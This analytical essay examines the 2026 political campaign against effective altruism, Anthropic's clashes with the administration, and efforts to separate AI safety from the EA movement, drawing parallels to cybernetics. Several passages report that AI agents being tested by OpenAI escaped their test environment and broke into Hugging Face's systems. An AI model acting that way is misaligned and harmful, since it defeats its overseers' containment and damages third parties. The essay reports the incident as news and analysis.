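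### The attack of September 2026

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic began when the company refused in February 2026 to remove restrictions on using its Claude model for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that act without human intervention, according to the philosopher Singer in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth criticised effective altruism by name during the dispute. But a company with no concern about human extinction could have refused on grounds of civil liberties or the laws of war.

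In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the development of AI that automates AI research.

In September the Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon resigned and issued his warning. Three days later, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed with him.

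Trump refused and called fears of AI catastrophe a hoax. On 15 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that Amodei's request came from a deeply rooted and rather dystopian ideology. The Defense Department posted the clip with a caption about the dangerous ideology of effective altruism. Singer believes this was the first time anyone had publicly linked Amodei's appeal to the movement.

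Other officials quickly joined in. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported the same day that effective altruism had become a target of leading voices in the administration. Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described officials casting effective altruists as the enemy. The Defense Department posted a picture of Trump saluting, with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

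On 24 September, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Axios had obtained a memo that it said was written by a Trump political adviser and was circulating in the White House. The memo's title presented it as opposition research, the material a campaign collects to use against a rival.

The memo called the movement globalist and sectarian, according to Yáñez-Richards, a reporter for the Spanish news agency EFE. AFP quotes the memo as accusing effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", presumably a reference to their concern for animals. Singer complains that the memo revived his most controversial views on unrelated ethical questions without explaining his reasons or showing that those views had influenced the movement.

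Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, because in both cases a small group claims special knowledge of the future and concludes that it must restrict everyone else for their own good. This is a fair warning about the temptations of power, but it would apply equally to epidemiologists who recommend a quarantine, and who are sometimes right to do so.

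### Whether the tie decided the outcome

Amodei and his allies failed to persuade the president, and the attacks may have made it harder for officials to support them. But Trump's side had already clashed with Anthropic over military use, which suggests that it used Amodei's ties to effective altruism mainly to attack him in an existing conflict. It also feared that a slowdown would hurt the economy and help China, and it would have had both objections even if Amodei had no such ties.

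If effective altruism had been the main obstacle, support from people outside the movement should have made a difference. Altman and Musk were much less closely identified with it than Amodei was, yet Trump, who had once praised Musk as a genius, still rejected what they had endorsed. Their support shows that they were willing to side publicly with Amodei, but it does not prove that they respected AI safety research, since an agreement between leading companies could also protect them from competition.

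Singer compares Trump's response with his treatment of climate change, where Trump also put his own opinion above the experts'. Climate scientists mostly work in conventional universities and journals. If Trump rejected their warnings too, AI safety researchers probably would not have persuaded him just by having more conventional social ties.

Critics of effective altruism also disagree about what is wrong with it. Trump's allies accused it of obstructing American industry. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in October in the left-leaning New Republic, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth and building an oligarchy. A politician who wants to avoid both attacks has some reason to keep away from effective altruists but could still vote for AI testing.

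Similar divisions appeared on the right. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces Humans First, a conservative campaign against dangerous AI, to a project of the Center for AI Safety with early money from Open Philanthropy. A campaigner quoted in the article attacked "Big Tech billionaires" for wanting to develop such AI without limits. The funding embarrassed a movement that defined itself against rich technologists, but populist conservatives had their own reasons for distrusting AI companies.

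### The Stanford Review's investigation

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed case that effective altruists had planned the whole episode. It claimed they had used the Hugging Face attack, the open letter and Coxon's resignation to win public support for a slowdown.

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped organise the letter. The Review connected Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through earlier jobs, political donations and a forum account, and Encode through its donors. It found similar links among staff at METR and Redwood Research, which published an independent investigation of the attack in August. It also reported whom some of these researchers had dated or married.

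Most of these links are poor evidence of a plot. Effective altruists funded much of early AI safety research, so people who have spent ten years in the field will usually have worked for, taken money from or befriended some of them. The same connections would exist whether the researchers had planned a campaign together or had each been alarmed by the same news.

The evidence about Coxon is stronger. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his warning, and his account was less than a week old and had no followers. He or someone helping him had clearly prepared the publicity. But people who resign in protest often speak to a reporter first, and preparation does not make a warning insincere or false.

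The Review's explanation also cannot account for what started the alarm. OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Effective altruists could influence how people interpreted the attack, but the Review offered no evidence that they had caused it. It also accepted that their recommendations might reduce existential risk, though it suspected them of other motives.

It also pointed to ties between Anthropic and Congress. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill. Anthropic was among the largest sources of campaign contributions for both men. Those contributions deserve scrutiny, but companies of every kind give money to politicians, and Anthropic's giving would look much the same if nobody there cared about effective altruism.

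### How the movement replied

Singer defended effective altruism mainly by describing its other work. He said donors had given more than $2.6 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, which estimates that this money will save over 340,000 lives. In a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, 61% wanted the movement's resources spent on reducing the present suffering of people and animals, while 35% favoured long-term causes, which then included AI safety.

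He also said he had never been an AI doomer and had often criticised the attention some effective altruists gave to extinction. But he thinks controlling AI has become urgent because AI could do enormous damage without killing everyone. His support for AI safety's current aims is useful evidence in its favour because he resisted the argument that first brought many effective altruists to the field.

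Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He wanted to respond to attacks by being more open. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can liked the movement's lack of a leader, but admitted that as a result "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

Robinson added that for many years global health had received much more of the movement's money than AI had, and that it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety. These replies answer the charge that effective altruists care only about science-fiction disasters. They are a weaker defense of AI safety, because most of the people warning about AI could still have come from the movement even if most of its money went to malaria nets.

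The attacks did not seem to be driving many effective altruists away. Robinson said the movement was recovering after several difficult years, and cited attendance at its New York conference in mid-October. Sounding hopeful is part of his job, but the White House had given the movement far more publicity than it could have bought, and he had noticed that people had become curious about it.

### A hearing in the Senate

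Members of Congress became more interested in AI safety in the same weeks. According to The Stanford Review, 27 of them reposted Coxon's warning. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger sympathetic to the field, quotes Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares said he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but when he arrived in Washington to meet one representative, about six came through the room asking questions such as how much time was left.

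A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on rogue AI agents. The witnesses included METR president Chris Painter, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The Stanford Review had named METR and Kokotajlo in its account of the effective altruist network. Their presence at the hearing suggests that senators were not shunning people with such ties.

One sympathetic observer thought the senators from both parties knew the Hugging Face case well and understood the fear of AI systems that build their own successors. One senator asked whether Congress should simply make this illegal. Attending a hearing and asking questions doesn't commit senators to anything, but the witnesses still had the kind of access that one might have expected the White House's campaign to take away.

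Companies also still paid attention to AI safety. METR and Redwood's investigation of OpenAI's agents ran to 91 pages, and 1,300 company employees had signed a letter asking the government to slow their industry. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft preferred to talk about AI's benefits, but their firms had always had more to gain from rapid growth than from warnings.

Up to November 2026, the attacks seem to have done little to reduce AI safety's influence on Congress or the companies. They may have reduced its influence more at the White House, where the movement's name had become an insult, although the White House had adopted some safety measures a few months earlier.

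### What the polls measure

Most Americans share at least part of the field's worry. In a survey by AP and the NORC research centre, which AP reported in October 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Two thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

Worry about AI was common before the summer's alarming news. Singer cites an Ipsos poll published in March in which 66% of American adults agreed that AI development needed to slow down. After Coxon's resignation, the Democratic pollster David Shor, quoted by Mowshowitz, found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The questions differ too much to show whether the worry grew, but the attacks on effective altruism evidently had not ended it.

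The evidence that people came to care more is clearer. Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week in September as in the previous year. It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Politicians respond more to issues that decide votes than to those that only worry people, so this rise may matter more to AI safety's influence than the share of people who fear AI.

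None of these polls measures trust in AI safety researchers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told AP he feared self-driving trucks would take his job, and he mentioned *The Terminator*. He could want strict controls on AI and still think effective altruists were a cult. Mowshowitz also describes polling in which the heads of AI companies, several of whom had just called for a slowdown, did even worse than politicians.

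AP also found that about three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Singer fears that Trump is turning AI safety into a partisan issue, as happened with climate change. If Republicans come to see it as something only their opponents care about, the field could lose influence for many years, even if people forget the attacks on effective altruism.

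Pollsters would have to ask about effective altruism by name to find out whether those attacks swayed the public. The surveys from early 2023 are now a poor guide because most Americans had not heard of the movement then, and the US government began telling them about it in September 2026.

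## Whether a field can separate itself from the community it came from

The attacks of September 2026 gave AI safety researchers another reason to distance themselves from effective altruism, which some had started doing years earlier. In the 1950s, a group of young computer researchers distanced themselves from cybernetics in much the same way, beginning with a new name.

### A name without Wiener

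John McCarthy used the term "artificial intelligence" in his 1955 proposal for the following year's Dartmouth meeting. In a draft review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1988) wrote that one reason he invented the term was "to escape association with" cybernetics. He thought cybernetics was misguided in focusing on analogue feedback, which uses continuously varying signals such as voltages. He also wanted to avoid having to either accept Norbert Wiener as a "guru" or argue with him.

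Neither reason involved a subculture, and the counterculture had not yet appeared in 1955. But a safety researcher who leaves effective altruism off her website may have a similar motive, since a different label lets her work without first deciding what she thinks of someone else's philosophy.

McCarthy's field also had its own method, which was to program computers rather than build special machines. He wrote that Wiener, John von Neumann and Warren McCulloch had not seen programming as the key to artificial intelligence.

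AI soon had its own money too. Around 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued that the US military was building large command and control systems without paying for the basic science behind them. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a new defence agency, offered to create and fund an office for this science if he would run it. ARPA hardly consulted established scientists. McCarthy thought AI would have developed much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and engineers.

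The name "artificial intelligence" probably did little by itself, since ARPA might well have paid for the same programs under another label. Even with a new method and a new sponsor, the field did not fully separate from cybernetics. Marvin Minsky told McCarthy that Wiener and von Neumann had not influenced him, but he did mention McCulloch, who had chaired the Macy conferences on cybernetics.

### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

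On 18 November 2025, AI safety's largest donor changed its name from Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives several reasons. The organisation had mostly served Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna but now worked with many donors. "Open" fitted less well because the organisation no longer published notes from nearly every conversation with experts. Outsiders also confused it with better-known organisations. In a forum discussion, Coefficient Giving staff added that some journalists had thought they were part of OpenAI, and some potential grantees had thought they came from the Open Society Foundations.

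Effective altruism is not among these reasons for the name change. Vox's *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025) calls the organisation "inescapably associated with" the movement. Alexander Berger, the organisation's chief executive, told Vox that the change was not meant to solve a problem.

His explanation is plausible. Coefficient Giving directed over $100 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna in 2024, and more than twice as much in 2025, according to his announcement (Coefficient Giving, 2025). But an organisation looking for new donors would also have a reason not to mention a movement that some of them distrust, so we can infer little about its motives from its silence about effective altruism.

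The new name cannot have created much distance, because the organisation kept its mission, its main donors and its way of choosing causes. In the announcement, it also claimed credit for having "jumpstarted" AI safety.

A larger change would be for other donors to fund the research. Coefficient Giving has turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can join, so someone could now support AI safety through it without taking a view on farmed animals. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that outside donors have so far given more than $300 million on Coefficient's recommendation, mostly for global health. AI safety would depend less on one couple if such donors gave similar sums to it.

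### What the Amodeis say

Dario Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, went further in an interview with Wired, saying that she was not an expert on the movement, did not identify with the terminology and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". The same article noted that her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had joined Anthropic in January 2025. Fortune (2025) had already reported that the company hired him without announcing it.

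Some effective altruists thought her answer was dishonest. One noted that Dario was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and had written a guest post for GiveWell's blog. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism also sat on a trust that could, in theory, have significant control over Anthropic. Another effective altruist quoted Daniela and Karnofsky's wedding website, which said they were both excited about effective altruism.

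Others thought it was unfair to use the wedding website. One said people had turned down leadership jobs in the movement because they didn't want their private lives discussed on its forum. So someone might avoid the label to protect their privacy, even if they had nothing to hide about their work.

An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist gave a more balanced description, and thought the company was far more influenced by the movement than almost any other large company, but far less than the movement's own organisations. Much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also came from effective altruists. The Amodeis could therefore share many of the movement's values and still have honest reasons for not calling themselves members.

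Daniela later said something closer to this when she compared her position to overlapping with a political ideology in some ways without having a political affiliation. The comparison is more convincing than her first answer because it admits the overlap.

Disavowals of effective altruism did not protect Anthropic in September 2026, when the Pentagon blamed Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development on the movement. A neutral listener might accept a disavowal, but an opponent can still point to someone's relatives, former housemates and old pledges.

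### Breaking up Effective Ventures

Until recently, many of effective altruism's best-known organisations were legally projects of two charities, one British and one American, both called Effective Ventures. The projects included the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. A lawsuit or an official inquiry into one of the charities could therefore cause trouble for projects that had nothing to do with it.

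FTX made this danger obvious. The Effective Ventures charities announced in *EV updates* that they had paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. A law firm they had hired found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. The charities also announced that their projects would become independent, which they said would make the movement more resilient and let each project pursue its own goals.

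Giving What We Can left Effective Ventures on 31 August 2024, and the Centre for the Governance of AI followed in November. Forethought, which had turned to research on managing a transition to superintelligent AI, left in February 2025. 80,000 Hours then set up a non-profit company and a charity, each with its own board (80,000 Hours, 2025). By early 2026, only the Centre for Effective Altruism and the grant-making funds it had absorbed remained.

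The break-up of Effective Ventures should limit legal risk, because a claim against one organisation no longer directly threatens the others. It does less to reduce dependence on one donor. According to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025), the British charity still got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. If its former projects continue to rely on the same donor, people who distrust AI safety because of who funds it will have no reason to change their minds.

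University centres separate a field from its community in a different way, because academics outside the movement have some say over appointments. But they also depend on a university's goodwill, as Heinz von Foerster found when Illinois closed his laboratory. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Global Priorities Institute, which shared a building with Effective Ventures, have both closed. Unless Oxford's reasons are known, their closure is weak evidence that the university was shunning the movement.

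Peer-reviewed journals and government institutes may do more than new charities to answer the charge that the community only listens to itself. A charity can have its own board and still publish on the same forum for the same readers. A journal with outside reviewers can reject a paper that everyone on the forum liked, and a government can refuse to fund the research behind it. The planned alignment journal would provide only part of this check if most of its reviewers came from the community.

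A field that relies on government institutes becomes dependent on election results. The American AI Safety Institute was facing layoffs soon after Trump returned to office. A government post also doesn't remove personal ties, as the reported objections to Paul Christiano's appointment showed. Britain's institute looks more secure for now, and its grants let researchers work on alignment without asking an effective altruist donor for money.

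### What newcomers gain

The main argument for separation is that it lets people join a field without taking on the identity of the community it came from. Suppose a computer science student wants to study why AI models deceive their users, but has no interest in longtermism and doubts that shrimp welfare matters much. If effective altruists control most of the jobs, grants and conferences, she has to spend years among people whose outlook she doesn't share, or choose another subject. At a publicly funded university lab, she could do the same research simply as a computer scientist.

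The Centre for Effective Altruism has met people who worry about being labelled "EA". One job candidate said she had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put the term on her résumé. She eventually applied to the Centre, so she was not hostile to the movement. People who like the movement less may never have applied, and nobody knows how many there are.

Newcomers could also make the research more believable. Critics fear that safety researchers interpret ambiguous results the same way because they share friends and expectations. If people without those ties and expectations reach the same conclusions, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among existing members. Persuading existing members to stop using the name would not have this benefit, because it depends on newcomers thinking independently.

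At the EA Global conference in New York, Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit, told AFP that effective altruism was based on values, not identity. The student could still have reason to worry about the label if she took the job, because a hiring committee or a politician may treat her as a member even if she doesn't consider herself one.

### When the links come out

Separation can backfire if people think it was meant to hide something. In September 2026 the blogger DataRepublican announced a map of the effective altruist network, after posters on X had spent days tracing the money behind calls for an AI slowdown. One of them, Kevin Bass, had pointed to non-profits such as METR. DataRepublican claimed that effective altruists wanted to be in charge of both AI development and AI safety.

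Much of DataRepublican's argument is poor. The blogger claims that effective altruists don't need to explain how AI could cause extinction, because they think any chance above zero justifies acting. Some may reason this way, but METR had just investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. DataRepublican also argues that effective altruists would be just as frightened in a world without AI, a claim nobody can check.

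But many of the financial links are real, and readers who had not heard of them could easily feel that someone had kept them secret. Orlowski (2026) had already made this accusation against Anthropic in February, writing in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* that the fallout from an interview with the company's philosopher Amanda Askell had revealed an influence "previously kept well hidden". Fortune had described Karnofsky's links to effective altruism a year earlier, so the influence was not well hidden. Daniela Amodei's remarks to Wired nevertheless made the accusation easier to believe.

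Even an innocent change can look suspicious. When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it replaced its single database of grants with featured grants for each fund. This may have suited donors who care about one cause, but someone trying to trace the organization's money could see it as an attempt to make that harder. The partisan watchdog InfluenceWatch complains that the renaming announcement did not mention a new non-profit that Tuna formed at the end of 2024.

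Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a group has something to hide. Suppose also that half of the groups with something to hide leave their effective altruist funding off their websites, but only a tenth of honest groups do. If this group leaves it off, the observer's estimate should rise to about 36%. If honest groups leave it off just as often, because they are all embarrassed by the label, the estimate should stay at 10%.

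In the survey a year after FTX failed, nearly a third of the effective altruists who responded had stopped using the name while still promoting the ideas or projects. Such an omission is therefore weaker evidence of wrongdoing than DataRepublican's readers might assume. But most readers won't know how common these omissions are, and a group can avoid suspicion by naming its funders.

A second objection is that separation may drive away the people who care most. Effective altruists discussing the Wired interview compared their movement's reputation to a commons. Each organisation gains staff and ideas from the community but has a reason to avoid the label in case the next scandal affects it. If the most cautious people drop the name first, the movement loses members others would have been glad to be associated with.

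AI safety could also suffer, because it still recruits through the movement. One participant guessed that Anthropic's leaders would be sad if 80,000 Hours started telling people not to work there. People who enter the field for moral reasons may also be more willing to criticise an employer than people who just wanted a good job. AI safety kept growing while Effective Ventures was breaking up, so there is little sign of such a loss so far. But Effective Ventures' projects left with their staff and purposes largely unchanged, so the break-up was a poor test of what would happen if the field cut itself off from the movement.

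### Explaining effective altruism openly

The Centre for Effective Altruism took the opposite course. Its board was open to other strategies when it was looking for a new chief executive after FTX collapsed, but under Zachary Robinson, who got the job, the Centre decided against winding down, breaking up or renaming itself. Robinson wanted it to promote the movement's principles and encourage the movement's members to say openly that they belonged.

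One of its most popular efforts was an April Fools' post that mocked people for calling themselves merely "EA-adjacent". The job candidate who had worried about her résumé read it, felt embarrassed and then applied.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that the number of people in its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, against a target of 7.5–10%, after falling moderately in the previous two years. The Centre also thought members had become more willing to defend the movement in public.

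The Centre had much less success improving the movement's reputation outside the community, and admits that this work had not yet produced important results. Research by Rethink Priorities in early 2025 found that people who knew of effective altruism mostly liked it, but their opinion was about the same as the year before. The Centre had hoped to have seven communications staff by the end of the year but had three, partly because the damage to the movement's reputation made some candidates nervous.

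Robinson kept to his approach when the White House attacked, and told AFP that the scrutiny was an opportunity to open up rather than retreat. The growth figures support his view that effective altruism can survive under its own name. They are weaker evidence that openness wins over critics, since people who join a programme run by the Centre are unlikely to have been very hostile.

AI safety organisations can combine this openness with separation. A laboratory could have its own board, hire people unfamiliar with effective altruism and submit its papers to outside reviewers, while stating on its website that effective altruists pay for much of its work. Critics could still object to the funding, but it would be much harder for them to present the link as a discovery.

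### Cybernetics under other names

The tools of cybernetics later did well under other names. Control engineers went on using feedback, and AI researchers eventually returned to ideas that cyberneticians had worked on. In 1943 McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts produced the first computational model of a nerve cell, a distant ancestor of today's neural networks. Neural networks took about six decades to re-enter mainstream AI, and *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (2025) calls them the most notable of the cybernetic ideas to do so.

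The computer scientist Michael Jordan sees this as a reversal of what McCarthy wanted. McCarthy's approach emphasised logic, but Jordan says in the passage reproduced as *On AI vs/as cybernetics* that Wiener's programme, with its close ties to statistics, pattern recognition and control theory, has come to dominate AI "under the banner of McCarthy's terminology". *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) similarly calls Wiener's programme the true predecessor of "embodied intelligence", the effort to build AI systems that act in the physical world through a body.

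So McCarthy avoided the association with cybernetics, even though his field still used its ideas. This is encouraging for anyone who mainly wants AI safety's findings to survive, since engineers could adopt a good test for deceptive models without knowing or caring who paid for it. It is less encouraging for people who want the field to last, because cybernetics received little of the credit or money that later went to its ideas under other names.

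The people who kept the name cybernetics moved towards education and design. The American Society for Cybernetics stopped functioning around the time von Foerster retired, and returned in the 1980s with this new emphasis. Robert Scott (2011), in *Heinz von Foerster's heuristics course*, links the change to the 1968–69 course, arguing that the course turned von Foerster towards criticising education and scientific objectivity.

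Albert Müller dates von Foerster's philosophical turn to some years before the course, so the course can hardly have started it. But if Scott is right about education and design, a course shaped by the counterculture influenced what the small surviving society cared about. Most of the engineers had left by then, leaving few members who might have pulled the society back towards engineering. Separation can therefore change the group that stays behind as well as the people who leave.

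More recently, the Australian National University has revived the old name with its School of Cybernetics. In an article first published by an Australian engineering academy and now on the school's website, the anthropologist Genevieve Bell argued that something was lost when "artificial intelligence" replaced "cybernetics". The Macy participants had thought about machines, people and the environment as one system, while the Dartmouth group mainly wanted a machine that could think. She wanted engineers to recover the wider view, though she admitted that Wiener's version had its "madness".

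*The new cybernetics*, from the ANU School of Cybernetics, describes research on "cyber-physical systems", such as drones and autonomous vehicles, which sense their surroundings and act on them. The school considers "AI" too vague and uses the old name partly because cybernetics always included the people around a machine. Its researchers have also studied how to govern rivers as AI comes into use in water management, a problem that mixes engineering with politics and ecology.

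Bell's history goes from the Macy conferences to Dartmouth and leaves out the communes and the *Whole Earth Catalog*. She could choose which part of the past to revive because few engineers now associate cybernetics with the communes or the catalog. One school is not enough to show that other scientists respect the field again, but a major university was willing to use the name. It did so more than forty years after von Foerster's laboratory closed, much longer than most AI safety researchers think they have.
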